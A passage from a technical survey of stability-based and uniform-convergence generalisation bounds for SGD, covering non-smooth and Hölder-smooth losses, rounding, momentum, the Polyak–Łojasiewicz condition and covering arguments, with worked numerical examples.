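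The run on ordinary examples never moves, because their loss is flat around the origin. The other run also stays at the origin until SGD picks the unusual example, which raises all q coordinates by η/K, just past ν. The ordinary loss is no longer flat there, and one of its subgradients points along the first coordinate alone, so the next ordinary step lowers w₁ by η. The other coordinates are still tied for the maximum, so the following steps lower w₂, w₃ and so on. Each of these steps is orthogonal to nearly all the earlier movement, so after j of them, all on examples that both runs share, the second run is about η√j from the origin.

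With small variations, the construction covers three methods, up to constant factors:

- SGD that samples with replacement, where the distance is at least of order min{1, T/n}·η√T + ηT/n
- SGD that repeats one randomly chosen order of the data, with the same rate
- full-batch gradient descent, where it is at least of order η√T + ηT/n from the start

All three results hold for both the average of the iterates and the last one, and the size of the domain, here a unit ball, caps the distance. Full-batch descent does not get the factor T/n because the unusual example contributes to its first step. That contribution is n times smaller than in SGD, but any shift past ν is enough. For smooth convex losses, the two methods had the same rate.

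The construction requires the runs to start exactly at the origin and an adversary to choose among the subgradients when coordinates are tied. Bassily and colleagues point out that a random starting point would destroy the construction, and that rotating the loss at random to compensate makes the lower bound vacuous. Although the two final models are far apart, their losses on both kinds of example are almost equal, since K is large and the ordinary loss is nearly zero at both points. Turning this distance into a difference in loss requires a test example that appears in neither sample. Uniform stability allows such an example, but the result, like the lower bounds for smooth losses, does not show that the generalisation gap itself is large.

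### What the extra term does to the step size

For the average of the iterates, adding the optimisation error to the stability bound gives

expected excess risk ≤ 2ηL²√T + 4ηL²T/n + D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2,

where D is again the distance from the starting point to a minimiser of the empirical risk. Take L = D = 1. The standard choice for a single pass is η = 1/√n and T = n, and it makes the first term equal to 2, whatever the size of the dataset. This is a failure of the method of proof, not of SGD: by the classical analysis of a single pass, the same step size gives an excess risk of order 1/√n, the best possible rate. A procedure can evidently be unstable in the parameters and still find a good model.

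A smaller step size and longer training restore the bound's 1/√n rate. With η = n^(−3/2) and T = n², the first two terms are 2/√n and 4/√n, and the optimisation error is about 1/(2√n). However, this choice requires n passes over the data. The table shows the trade-off for n = 50,000, with the best constant step size in each row.

| Passes | Steps | Step size | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
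| 1 | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.13 |
| 10 | 500,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.027 |
| 50,000 | 2.5 billion | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 |

At first the bound falls only as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. For comparison, the classical bound for one pass is 0.0045, and the smooth stability bound after ten passes is 0.0065.

No step-size schedule avoids the need for order n² steps. The optimisation error is of order 1/√n only if the step sizes sum to at least order √n. The stability term is of order 1/√n only if the square root of the sum of their squares is at most of order 1/√n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the step sizes is at most √T times that square root, so T must be at least of order n².

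Training for T > n² steps does not worsen the bound's 1/√n rate if the step size is η = √n/T, because every term then stays at order 1/√n or below. Bassily and colleagues remark that no constant step size can recover the optimal rate when T grows faster than n², but this is true of the step size in their calculation, 1/(4√(Tn)), and not of every constant step size.

Strong convexity helps less than one might hope. If the loss is μ-strongly convex, a step on a shared example shrinks the squared distance by a factor 1 − 2ημ before adding 4η²L². The two effects balance, and for any T and η up to 1/(2μ),

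expected gap ≤ L²√(2η/μ) + 2L²/(μn).

The second term is the bound for smooth, strongly convex losses. The first term arises because the loss is not smooth. It does not grow with training or shrink as n increases, and for η = 0.1 and μ = 0.01 it is about 4.5. Reducing it to order 1/√n requires a step size of order μ/n. The bound applies to support vector machines, which minimise the hinge loss plus a quadratic regulariser.

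### Between smooth and kinked

Many losses are neither smooth nor sharply kinked. Raising the hinge loss to a power between 1 and 2, for instance, rounds off the corner without making the gradient change at a bounded rate. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* covers the whole range with the condition

‖∇f(w; z) − ∇f(w′; z)‖ ≤ β‖w − w′‖^α,

known as Hölder continuity of the gradient. The exponent α is 1 for smooth losses and 0 for losses with kinks. For the hinge loss raised to the power q, α is q − 1.

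Under this condition, convexity implies that ⟨g, v − w⟩, in the middle term of the squared distance, is at least a constant times ‖g‖^((1+α)/α). The exponent is 2 for smooth losses and larger for all others. When the gradients differ greatly, the middle term outweighs η²‖g‖² and the step brings the runs closer together. Only a gradient difference of order η^(α/(1−α)) or less can push them apart, so the squared distance grows by at most order η^(2/(1−α)) per step. This bound is η² at α = 0, as before, and η⁴ at α = 1/2. For small η, it vanishes as α approaches 1.

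Over T steps these increments can add up to a distance of order η^(1/(1−α))·√T. Inserting the standard choice for one pass, η = 1/√n and T = n, shows where the difficulty begins. At α = 0 the result is a constant, and at α = 1/2 it is exactly 1/√n. From α = 1/2 upwards, the lack of smoothness therefore does not affect the rate at all, and only below that does SGD need more steps:

| Power of the hinge loss | α | Step size | Steps for excess risk of order 1/√n |
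|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | n^(−3/2) | n² |
| 1.25 | 1/4 | n^(−0.9) | n^1.4 |
| 1.5 | 1/2 | n^(−1/2) | n |
| 2 | 1 | n^(−1/2) | n |

For n = 50,000 and constants of 1, the second row gives about 3.8 million steps, or 76 passes, compared with 50,000 passes in the first row. In general, the number of steps is of order n^((2−α)/(1+α)) for α below 1/2. The paper measures the distance on average over samples and replaced examples, while Bassily and colleagues take the worst case. Both analyses give n² steps for the hinge loss, so averaging over the data does not by itself remove the extra term from the bound.

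Spreading the data over several machines does not remove it either. In decentralised SGD, each of m machines holds n examples, takes its own steps and averages its parameters with those of its neighbours. Zeng and Lei (2025), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Decentralized SGD*, give what they describe as the first optimal stability-based bounds for this method on non-smooth losses. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD*, report the rate as

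η√T/(1 − λ²) + ηT/(mn),

where λ is 0 if all machines communicate with each other and close to 1 if information travels slowly. More machines shrink the second term but not the first. The 2026 paper replaces the factor 1/(1 − λ²) by 1/√(1 − λ), which at λ = 0.99 means 10 instead of 50. Its result also holds when each pick depends on the previous one, because every step uses exactly one example per machine however the machines choose it. One of its other claims cannot be right. Wang and colleagues state an excess risk of order log(mn)/(mn)^(3/2) for non-smooth convex losses, but no method can do better than order 1/√(mn) on all of them.

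### Rounding makes smooth losses behave like kinked ones

Computers store parameters with finite precision, and rounding introduces a kind of non-smoothness because two nearly equal numbers on either side of a threshold round to different values. Shin and Park (2026) study how this affects stability in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*. In their model, every parameter is a multiple of a fixed spacing Δ, and each update rounds every coordinate of η times the gradient to a multiple of Δ. The losses are convex, Lipschitz and smooth, so the steps would be non-expansive without rounding.

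An example with two parameters shows how rounding changes this. Let the loss be 0.2(w₁ + w₂)² + 0.3Δw₂ and take η = 1. At the origin, the gradient is (0, 0.3Δ), which rounds to zero, so a run there does not move. At (Δ, 0), the gradient is (0.4Δ, 0.7Δ), which rounds to (0, Δ), so a second run moves to (Δ, −Δ). The distance between the two runs grows from Δ to 1.41Δ, whereas with exact arithmetic it would have shrunk to 0.72Δ.

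As with kinks, this cannot happen with a single parameter, where rounding never changes the order of two runs in a way that increases their distance. For SGD that always rounds to the nearest grid point, Shin and Park prove that uniform stability is at most

- (2ηL + Δ)LT/n for d = 1
- min{1, T/n} · 8ηL²T for d > 1

Both have matching lower bounds in T and n. For d = 1, the lower bound is of order (2ηL − Δ)LT/n when ηL is above Δ/2. For two or more parameters, it is of order min{1, T/n}·Δ²T, for a step size of 1 and a loss whose Lipschitz constant is Δ. The stability of the rounded method can therefore grow like T²/n during the first pass, compared with T^(3/2)/n for exact SGD on losses with kinks. The rates differ because rounding can increase the distance itself by order Δ per step, while kinks increase the *squared* distance by a fixed amount per step.

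The upper bound for d > 1 does not use convexity or smoothness. It follows from little more than the facts that the two runs are identical until SGD picks the changed example and that afterwards neither can travel further than the length of its path. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, coarse rounding removes all the benefit of convexity and smoothness.

Full-batch descent with the same rounding is worse still. Suppose each example is z = 0 or z = 1, the loss is −zLw, and ηL = Δ. The average gradient is proportional to the fraction of ones in the sample. If slightly fewer than half the examples are ones, every update rounds to zero and the parameter never moves. If slightly more than half are ones, the parameter moves by Δ at every step. Replacing one example can switch between these two cases, so uniform stability is of order ΔLT for any n. The generalisation gap is smaller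 because the probability that a random sample is that close to the threshold is only of order 1/√n. For data with two possible values, Shin and Park prove that the gap is at most 2ηL²T/√n, and they give an example where it is of order ΔLT/√n. The worst case therefore overstates the gap by a factor of order √n, but the gap still exceeds the T/n rate of exact arithmetic.

Rounding at random, up or down with probabilities that make the expected value correct, removes the sharp threshold but brings in the dimension. Suppose two points differ by ℓ/√d in each of d coordinates, so that their distance is ℓ. If both use the same random numbers, a given coordinate rounds to different grid points with probability ℓ/(Δ√d), and then differs by Δ. The expected squared distance after rounding is d · Δ² · ℓ/(Δ√d) = Δℓ√d, so the distance itself grows like d^(1/4). For a hundred million parameters, that factor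 is 100. Shin and Park show that the effect reaches the gap and not just the stability bound: after a single step, the gap can be of order √(η√d)/n, with L and Δ held constant and η√d at least of order 1. For T steps of SGD they bound the distance by

8ηLT/n + min{1, T/n} · √(2ΔηL√d · T).

The second term has the same dependence on T and n as the extra term for kinks, and it goes to zero as Δ does. If the loss is a sum of functions that each depend on one coordinate, random rounding is non-expansive on average, and for η below 1/β the second term improves to (T/n)√(2ΔηL√d).

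These results do not apply directly to how people usually train networks in low precision. Shin and Park note that common methods keep a high-precision copy of the parameters and round only inside the model's calculations, and that the spacing of floating-point numbers varies with their magnitude. Their analysis also assumes exact gradients before rounding, but it shows that the smooth convex rates depend on exact arithmetic as well as on the shape of the loss.

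## Stability bounds that use the training loss or special structure

In the stability bounds above, every step on the changed example can push the two runs apart by up to 2ηL, where L is the largest gradient norm in the domain. Most gradients in a real run are much smaller, and those on examples the model already fits are close to zero. For least-squares regression on the whole space, L is infinite. For non-convex losses, the smoothness constant β loosens the bounds more than L does, because it appears in the exponent of T. Some papers replace L with the training loss, and others replace β with assumptions about the curvature, the gradients or the architecture.

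### The training loss in place of the Lipschitz constant

A β-smooth loss that is never negative satisfies

‖∇f(w; z)‖² ≤ 2β f(w; z).

A non-negative β-smooth loss f satisfies ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2βf, which is called the self-bounding property. It holds because a gradient step of size 1/β lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β), and a non-negative loss cannot fall by more than its current value. The two sides of the inequality are equal for f(w) = ½(w − z)², where β = 1.

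Uniform stability cannot exploit this, because it considers the worst example, on which the loss may be large however well the model fits the rest. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* therefore averages over the data. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ again be the sample S with a fresh example in place of zᵢ, and let A(S) be the output of training on S. The on-average model stability ε is given by

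ε² = E (1/n) Σᵢ ‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖².

The expected gap is the expected average of f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ) − f(A(S); zᵢ). Smoothness bounds each difference by the length of the gradient at A(S) times the distance between the two models, plus β/2 times the squared distance. The self-bounding property turns the average squared gradient into the training loss, so

expected gap ≤ √(2β E F̂(A(S))) · ε + (β/2)ε².

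A small training loss thus shrinks the first term even if the two models are some way apart. This step does not need convexity, but the bound on ε does. For convex losses and η up to 2/β, steps on shared examples do not increase the distance, and steps on the changed example increase it by an amount that depends on the current loss. The result is

ε² ≤ 8e(1 + T/n)(β/n) Σₜ ηₜ² E F̂(wₜ).

It remains to bound the training loss along the run. For a constant step size of at most 1/(2β), a standard optimisation argument gives

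η² Σₜ E F̂(wₜ) ≤ ηD² + 2η²T · F(w\*),

where D is now the distance from the start to the best parameters w\*. If F(w\*) is zero, the right-hand side does not grow with T at all. Take η = 1/(2β) and T = n. Then ε² is of order D²/n, the training loss is of order βD²/n, and the gap is of order 1/n. The optimisation error is of order 1/n too, and hence so is the excess risk.

If the bound uses L instead of the training loss, the choice of ηT must balance a stability term of order ηT/n against an optimisation error of order 1/(ηT). Their product is of order 1/n, so their sum is at least of order 1/√n, even if some parameters fit everything perfectly.

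In the running example (n = 50,000, ten passes, η = 0.1, β = D = 1), the earlier bound on the gap was 2. If F(w\*) = 0, the new formulas give 0.00035 for the average of the iterates. For long training this bound grows like T/n², and it stays below 1 for about 46,000 passes, compared with five for the earlier bound. But it is very sensitive to noise. It rises to 0.035 when F(w\*) = 0.001 and to 3.5 when F(w\*) = 0.1, which is worse than the earlier bound. The 1/n rate holds only if F(w\*) is of order 1/n, here about 0.00002. More noise requires smaller steps, and the rate goes back to 1/√n.

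The best loss cannot be near zero when labels are noisy. The logistic loss is never exactly zero, but if a unit vector u separates the classes with margin m, the parameters (log n/m)·u have a loss of at most 1/n. Comparing SGD with these parameters instead of a minimiser increases the bound only by a factor of (log n/m)². A near-zero best loss does not improve the bound for the hinge loss, because the hinge gradient keeps the same length until the loss reaches zero. For losses of intermediate smoothness, with the exponent α from the previous section, Lei and Ying prove a low-noise rate of n^(−(1+α)/2).

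These assumptions are easier to check than most. An ordinary training log gives the sum of training losses, and the test loss of any trained model estimates an upper bound on F(w\*). However, convexity fails for neural networks. Without it, the recursion still has the training loss in place of L², but it also multiplies the squared distance by (1 + ηβ)² at every step. A small training loss then prevents new disturbances but doesn't stop existing ones from growing.

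### Momentum

Subtracting the noise, so that the bound uses only the excess of the training loss over its minimum, fails in general. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, explain that it would give a rate of 1/n for all smooth convex losses, contradicting a known lower bound of order 1/√n. The subtraction works under the strong growth condition, which bounds the average squared gradient of the individual examples by a constant times the squared gradient of F̂, so all individual gradients vanish wherever the gradient of F̂ does.

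Their main result extends the low-noise bounds to SGD with momentum. In its simplest form this method keeps a running sum of gradients,

mₜ = θmₜ₋₁ + ∇f(wₜ₋₁; z), wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − ηmₜ,

with θ between 0 and 1, often 0.9. Hardt and colleagues had conjectured that momentum might speed up training at the expense of generalisation. For smooth convex losses, Lei and colleagues prove

ε² ≤ ( 2(1 + θ)²/(1 − θ)³ + T/((1 − θ)²n) ) · (8eβη²/n) Σₜ E F̂(wₜ),

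provided η is at most (1 − θ)²/(β(1 + θ)(3 − θ)). They conclude that momentum increases the distance by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − θ)^(3/2), which is about 32 for θ = 0.9.

That factor overstates the harm, because momentum also lengthens the steps. Each gradient stays in the running sum and eventually moves the parameters by η/(1 − θ) times the gradient, where η/(1 − θ) is ten times η in this case. For plain SGD with steps of that length, the bracket is (2 + T/n)/(1 − θ)². If the training losses are the same, the bound on the distance with momentum is 2.6 times the bound for this version of plain SGD after ten passes, and only 3% larger after a thousand.

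With T at least of order n/(1 − θ) and a step size that falls like 1/T, the excess risk is of order √(F(w\*)/n), or 1/n if F(w\*) is below 1/n. Setting θ = 0 gives the same result for plain SGD. Attia and Koren constructed a smooth convex problem on which the uniform stability of Nesterov's accelerated method deteriorates exponentially with T. Both results can be true because Attia and Koren use full-batch gradients, let the momentum approach 1 during training, and measure the worst case.

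### Non-convex examples with a convex average

The easiest non-convex case is a loss that is non-convex on single examples but convex when averaged over the sample. This happens when training a classifier to rank positive examples above negative ones. The natural loss compares pairs of examples, and a known reformulation uses one example at a time but is convex only on average.

A step on a shared example may then push the two runs apart. But the middle term of the squared distance, −2η⟨g, v − w⟩, is still at most zero on average over the random pick, and smoothness limits η²‖g‖² to η²β² times the squared distance. The squared distance therefore grows by a factor of at most 1 + η²β² per step, compared with (1 + ηβ)² in the general non-convex analysis. The growth over a whole run is at most exp(β² Σₜ ηₜ²), which does not depend on T when the step size is 1/√T. With this step size and T of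 order n, Lei and Ying obtain an excess risk of order 1/√n, as for convex losses.

If the average loss is μ-strongly convex and the steps are about 2/(μt), the distance is at most of order (L/μ)(1/√(nT) + 1/n). This bound falls as T grows, and for T of order n the excess risk is of order 1/(μn). In least-squares regression, no single example gives a strongly convex loss, but SGD started at zero never leaves the span of the inputs. Within that span the average loss is strongly convex, and μ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. One can compute this eigenvalue from the data, but it may be tiny. For independent standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, it is about (1 − √(d/n))², which is 0.25 for d = n/4 and 0.003 for d = 0.9n.

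### Curvature near the starting point

For losses that are non-convex even on average, the bound of Hardt and colleagues for steps of c/t grows like T^(βc/(βc+1))/n. Here β is the largest curvature anywhere, although the recursion requires only the curvature along the paths of the two runs. In 2018 Kuzborskij and Lampert used this to replace β by the expected curvature at the starting point plus a term for how much that curvature can change during training. They keep steps of order 1/t and bound the expected loss gap. Their bound still grows with T, but the exponent is smaller if training starts in a flat region.

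In the running example with steps of 1/t, the non-convex bound was 0.04 for a curvature of 1. If the curvature stayed at 0.1 throughout, the bound would be 0.0014. A practitioner can estimate the curvature at the start of training, even for a large network, and could use the estimate to choose among several starting points. The allowance is the weak part because it requires second derivatives that change at a bounded rate. The parameters can also travel up to 13.7 in this example, so the curvature measured at the start may not describe the rest of the run.

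For convex losses, Kuzborskij and Lampert replace one factor of L with the standard deviation of the gradients across examples. According to Lei and Ying, this bound still needs bounded gradients and does not reach the 1/n rate, even when F(w\*) = 0.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A function satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ if

‖∇F̂(w)‖² ≥ 2μ( F̂(w) − min F̂ ).

Some stability bounds assume that the gradient can be small only where the training loss is close to its minimum. Strong convexity implies this condition, but some non-convex functions and some functions with a whole curve of minimisers also satisfy it. Charles and Papailiopoulos introduced it to stability analysis in 2018, for algorithms that converge to a global minimum.

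It gives a loss gap of order 1/n by a short argument. Train one model on S and another on S⁽ⁱ⁾, and let e be the expected amount by which the second model's average loss on S exceeds the first model's. By symmetry, e is also the expected amount by which the first model does worse on S⁽ⁱ⁾. Multiply both comparisons by n and add them. The losses on shared examples cancel, which leaves each model's advantage on the one example that only it has seen. Averaged over i, each advantage has the expected gap as its expected value, so

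expected gap = n · e.

Now suppose that training reaches a minimum. The second model has zero gradient on S⁽ⁱ⁾, so its gradient on S comes only from the exchanged example and has length at most 2L/n. The condition turns this into e ≤ 2L²/(μn²), and therefore

expected gap ≤ 2L²/(μn).

This is the same bound as for smooth, strongly convex losses, and it holds whichever minimiser each run finds. If training stops before reaching a minimiser, the bound becomes 4L²/(μn) plus n/μ times the expected squared gradient norm of F̂ at the output. Longer training tightens this bound as long as the gradient keeps shrinking. A constant step size suffices if some choice of parameters fits every example, since SGD then converges geometrically under the condition. In general, SGD needs decreasing step sizes. The classical optimisation error is then of order 1/T, so T must be of order n² for the extra term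 to fall to order 1/n.

The condition is much stronger than it looks. It makes every point with zero gradient a global minimum, and even the two-weight network from the first section violates that. At a = b = 0, the gradient of ½(a·tanh(bx) − y)² is zero for every example, while the loss is ½y². Away from the origin the picture is better. For a single example, the squared gradient is twice the loss times

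tanh²(bx) + a²x²/cosh⁴(bx),

which is positive near any solution with y ≠ 0. So the condition holds near a solution and fails at the origin. For real networks one can compute the ratio of squared gradient to excess loss at the points that training visits, which is a sensible check but says nothing about other points.

The size of μ matters just as much. If a network fits random labels perfectly, its generalisation gap does not shrink with n, so the bound implies that μ is at most of order L²/n. Assuming that μ stays fixed as n grows therefore rules out memorisation, which is a large part of what a theory of generalisation should explain.

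### Bounds on gradients

Without such a condition, SGD may stop at a poor local minimum, and there is no good bound on its excess risk. Optimisation theory for non-convex losses usually settles for showing that the gradient becomes small. Lei (2023), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems*, transfers this to new data by bounding the gap between gradients:

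E‖∇F(A(S)) − ∇F̂(A(S))‖ ≤ 4ε + √(V/n).

Here ε is the root-mean-square change in the gradient when one training example changes, measured on the example where this change is largest, and V is the expected variance of the gradient across examples. The second term is the sampling error, which would be present even for fixed parameters. It appears because positive and negative errors cannot cancel once we take the length of a vector, as with the expected absolute gap.

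A gradient gap gives little information about a loss gap. A run of the two-weight network that starts at the origin never moves and so learns nothing, even though its gradient gap and population gradient are both zero. A small gradient implies a small excess risk only under something like the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for the population risk.

Lei bounds ε by treating the whole run as burn-in. The two runs differ only if SGD picks the changed example, which happens with probability at most T/n. In that case, their gradients differ by at most 2G, since each has length at most G. This gives ε ≤ 2G√(T/n) for any step size. The population gradient at a randomly chosen iterate is then of order √(T/n) + √η + 1/√(ηT). The best choice is T of order n^(2/3) and η of order n^(−1/3), which gives a population gradient of order n^(−1/6).

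For losses with kinks, gradients are a poor measure of progress. The function |w| has slope 1 or −1 arbitrarily close to its minimum. Lei assumes that the loss is ρ-weakly convex, which means that adding (ρ/2)‖w‖² makes it convex, and uses the gradient of a smoothed risk, the Moreau envelope:

F_λ(w) = min over v of F(v) + ‖w − v‖²/(2λ), with λ = 1/(2ρ).

If the gradient of F_λ is small at w, then w is close to a point where F is nearly stationary. For |w|, the envelope is a parabola near zero, so its slope shrinks towards the minimum. If the outputs of two neighbouring runs are at most ε apart on average, the gap between the smoothed gradients is at most 4G/√n + √(32Gρε). The square root of ε arises because strong convexity of the inner problem turns a difference in value into a squared distance. The final rate is again n^(−1/6), with constant steps and T of order n^(2/3).

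Weakly convex functions can have kinks where the slope jumps up, as in |⟨w, x⟩² − y|, but not kinks where it drops. Ordinary ReLU networks have kinks of the second kind. For example, when a, x and y are positive, the loss ½(a·max(0, bx) − y)² is flat for b < 0 and starts to fall at b = 0, and adding a quadratic term cannot make that corner convex.

In *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption and allow gradients with infinite variance, which some experiments suggest occur in deep learning. For smooth losses, they assume only that the p-th moment of the gradient noise is finite for some p between 1 and 2. They cut the noise off at a threshold, bound the variance of what remains and the average size of what they removed, and choose the threshold that balances the two bounds. The sampling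 term becomes n^(−(p−1)/p), which is n^(−1/3) for p = 1.5.

Chen and colleagues' algorithms for smooth losses are variants of SGD that limit the length of each update. Clipped SGD shortens long gradients, and normalised SGD gives every update the same length. They bound the population gradient by order n^(−(p−1)/(3(3p−2))) for clipped SGD and by order n^(−(p−1)/(7p−6)) for normalised SGD. The second bound shrinks faster as n grows. The step size is constant during each run but depends on n.

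For losses with kinks of any kind, the theorem bounds Goldstein stationarity. A point is nearly stationary in this sense if some weighted average of gradients within a distance δ of it is close to zero. Points near the minimum of |w| qualify because the slopes 1 and −1 average to zero. The theorem covers downward kinks, so it could apply to ReLU networks, but it is for online-to-nonconvex conversion, a more elaborate method, and not for plain SGD.

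None of these theorems gives a useful bound after even one pass over the data. The table sets all constants to 1 and takes n = 50,000. Its last column gives the rate from the usual optimisation analysis when the same method makes a single pass, using a new example at every step. Each gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, so no stability argument is needed.

| Setting | Steps in the theorem | Bound through stability | One pass over new examples |
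|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, SGD | 1,360 | n^(−1/6) ≈ 0.16 | n^(−1/4) ≈ 0.07 |
| Weakly convex, SGD | 1,360 | n^(−1/6) ≈ 0.16 | n^(−1/4) ≈ 0.07 |
| Heavy-tailed with p = 1.5, clipped SGD | 37 | n^(−1/15) ≈ 0.49 | n^(−1/5) ≈ 0.11 |
| Any kinks with p = 2, Goldstein | 660 | n^(−1/5) ≈ 0.11 | n^(−1/3) ≈ 0.03 |

The older analysis gives the better bound in every row. The inequalities that link stability to gradients are still useful because they hold for any algorithm and any T, but a bound on ε that stays small after the first pass is missing.

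### Homogeneous networks

Ma and colleagues bound the loss gap beyond the first pass over the data. Their networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^H. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, and H is the number of layers without normalisation. The main theorem uses the loss max(0, −y·output) and measures both the empirical and population risks after rescaling the weights to length 1.

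A step of size η changes the direction of the weights as much as a step of size η‖w‖^(H−2) would on the unit sphere. With H = 3, if the weights shrink like 1/√t, steps of 1/√t act like steps of 1/t. The weights do shrink, because this loss is smallest at w = 0, but only while the training loss is positive. The theorem therefore assumes that the rescaled training loss never falls below half of F₀, the lowest population risk on the sphere. This is the opposite of the low-noise setting, and a network that fits all its noisy labels violates the assumption. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since a training loss below F₀/2 already implies a generalisation gap of more than F₀/2.

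For smooth losses the bound is of order T^(m/(m+1))/n with

m = (4c/F₀)(M + β/H),

where M is the largest loss on the sphere and c ≥ 1 depends on the step size. M is at least F₀, so m exceeds 4, and the bound can be useful only for T below order n^(5/4), or about 15 passes for n = 50,000. Realistic constants are worse. Ma and colleagues illustrate their conditions with the loss (v₁² + 2v₂²)^(3/2), for which F₀ = 1, M ≈ 2.8, β ≈ 17 and m ≈ 34. With these values and c = 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible gap after about two passes. A second version of the theorem drops the Lipschitz assumption by using on-average model stability, and it raises the limit on T from order n^(1+1/m), about 1.4 passes here, to about 1.6.

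They also prove that step sizes of 1/√t can reduce the training loss polynomially in T, whereas step sizes of 1/t may reduce it only as a power of log T. The proof assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on the sphere with a constant above 4H²M. For their illustrative loss, 4H²M is about 102, but they report a constant of only 19.7, so the example does not satisfy this assumption.

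## Uniform convergence over the whole parameter set

Stability bounds for non-convex losses fail after a few passes because two runs of SGD can drift apart. Uniform convergence avoids this problem by bounding the generalisation gap at every parameter vector in the domain at once. Neither the step size nor T appears in the bound. The same bound holds even if a practitioner stops when the training loss looks best, restarts from other initial values and keeps the best of a hundred runs.

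The gain can be large even for a loss on which stability analysis fails. Take the earlier loss f(w; z) = 3/8 − w²/2 − zw, with w and z between −½ and ½, on which SGD with a constant step size of 0.1 is unstable however large n is. The term w²/2 is the same for every example, so it cancels from the gap, which is w times the difference between the sample mean and the true mean of z. For n = 50,000, that difference is below 0.006 with probability 95%, by Hoeffding's inequality. The gap is then at most 0.003 for every w, including SGD's output after any number of steps.

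### The covering argument

With more parameters the gap is rarely so simple, but a general argument needs to assume only that the loss is L-Lipschitz on a ball of radius R and that, at any fixed w, the losses on two examples differ by at most B.

1. Cover the ball. Pick points in it that are more than r apart until no more fit. Every w is then within r of a chosen point. Balls of radius r/2 around the chosen points do not overlap and fit inside a ball of radius R + r/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 2R/r)^d points, which is at most N = (3R/r)^d for r ≤ R.
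2. Apply Hoeffding's inequality at each chosen point with failure probability δ/N. The gap there is at most B√(log(2N/δ)/(2n)).
3. Add up the failure probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at all the chosen points together.
4. Extend it to the rest of the ball. Moving from w to the nearest chosen point changes F and F̂ by at most Lr each.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the ball therefore satisfies

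|F(w) − F̂(w)| ≤ B√( (d log(3R/r) + log(2/δ)) / (2n) ) + 2Lr.

The number of points is exponential in d, but it enters the bound only through its logarithm. Taking r of order (B/L)√(d/n) gives a bound of order B√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The argument uses neither convexity nor smoothness, and *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) states the result for arbitrary Lipschitz losses.

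Logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1 and R = 1 has L = B = 1. For d = 100, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a covering radius of 0.003 gives a bound of about 0.09. This is clearly better than the stability bound for convex losses, which was 2 after ten passes with steps of 0.1 and limited only the expected gap.

For a network with ten million parameters and the same constants, the formula gives about 26. Bringing the bound back to 0.09 would take five billion examples. No choice of r brings it below 1 once d exceeds about 0.4n (20,000 here). Many later bounds replace d with norms of the weights, but *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes these as vacuous at practical scale too.

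The dimension is not always a real obstacle. For the linear loss −⟨w, z⟩, the largest gap over the ball is R times the distance between the sample mean and the true mean of z. If the examples have length at most 1, this distance is about 1/√n or less in any dimension. A similar result holds for any loss that depends on w only through ⟨w, x⟩. Its proof uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses in a set can match random signs. For logistic regression it gives

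2LR/√n + B√(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

which is 0.015 in the example, whether there are a hundred inputs or ten million. The covering argument misses this because it treats all directions in parameter space as equally free to produce large gaps.

### Convex problems where uniform convergence fails

One might hope that convexity always removes the dimension in this way. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan (2009, 2010) showed that it does not. In a simplified form of their construction, an example is a string of d random bits α₁, …, α_d, and the loss is

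f(w; α) = ½ Σᵢ αᵢwᵢ²

on the unit ball. Each coordinate has bit zero in all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If d is 2ⁿ or more, then with probability at least 63% some coordinate j is never active in the sample. The unit vector along j has zero empirical risk and a population risk of ¼, so the gap is ¼.

The problem is still easy to learn. The best parameters are w = 0, SGD started there never moves, and one pass from any other start has an expected excess risk of order 1/√n. The gap is large at parameters that a sensible method need not visit. An empirical minimiser, meaning a w with the lowest possible empirical risk, can still be bad, and the vector along j is an example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also added a small term that makes the only empirical minimiser a bad one.

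They found that strong convexity prevents this. Let ŵ and ŵ′ minimise the empirical risks of two samples that differ in one example. By strong convexity, each minimiser beats the other on its own sample by at least (μ/2)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖². Add the two inequalities. The shared examples cancel, and the Lipschitz condition bounds what remains:

μ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖² ≤ (2L/n)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖.

The minimisers are therefore at most 2L/(μn) apart, and the expected excess risk is at most 2L²/(μn) in any dimension. This stability argument does not need smoothness, because it involves no SGD steps that could push two runs apart where the loss is not differentiable.

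For a loss that is only convex, one can add the regulariser (μ/2)‖w‖² with μ = 2L/(R√n). The regulariser adds at most μR²/2 to the excess risk, which is at most 2LR/√n in total. With L = R = 1 and n = 50,000, this bound is 0.009. Generalisation therefore depends on which method fits the data, and a bound that holds for all methods cannot reflect this.

### How many examples an empirical minimiser needs

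The example above needs a dimension exponential in n, so twenty training examples require a million parameters. Feldman reduced this to a dimension proportional to n. Coordinate axes provide only d bad directions, but there can be exponentially many if they need only be far from parallel. Feldman uses a set W of at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most ½.

Each example is a random subset V of W that includes each vector with probability ½, and its loss on the unit ball is

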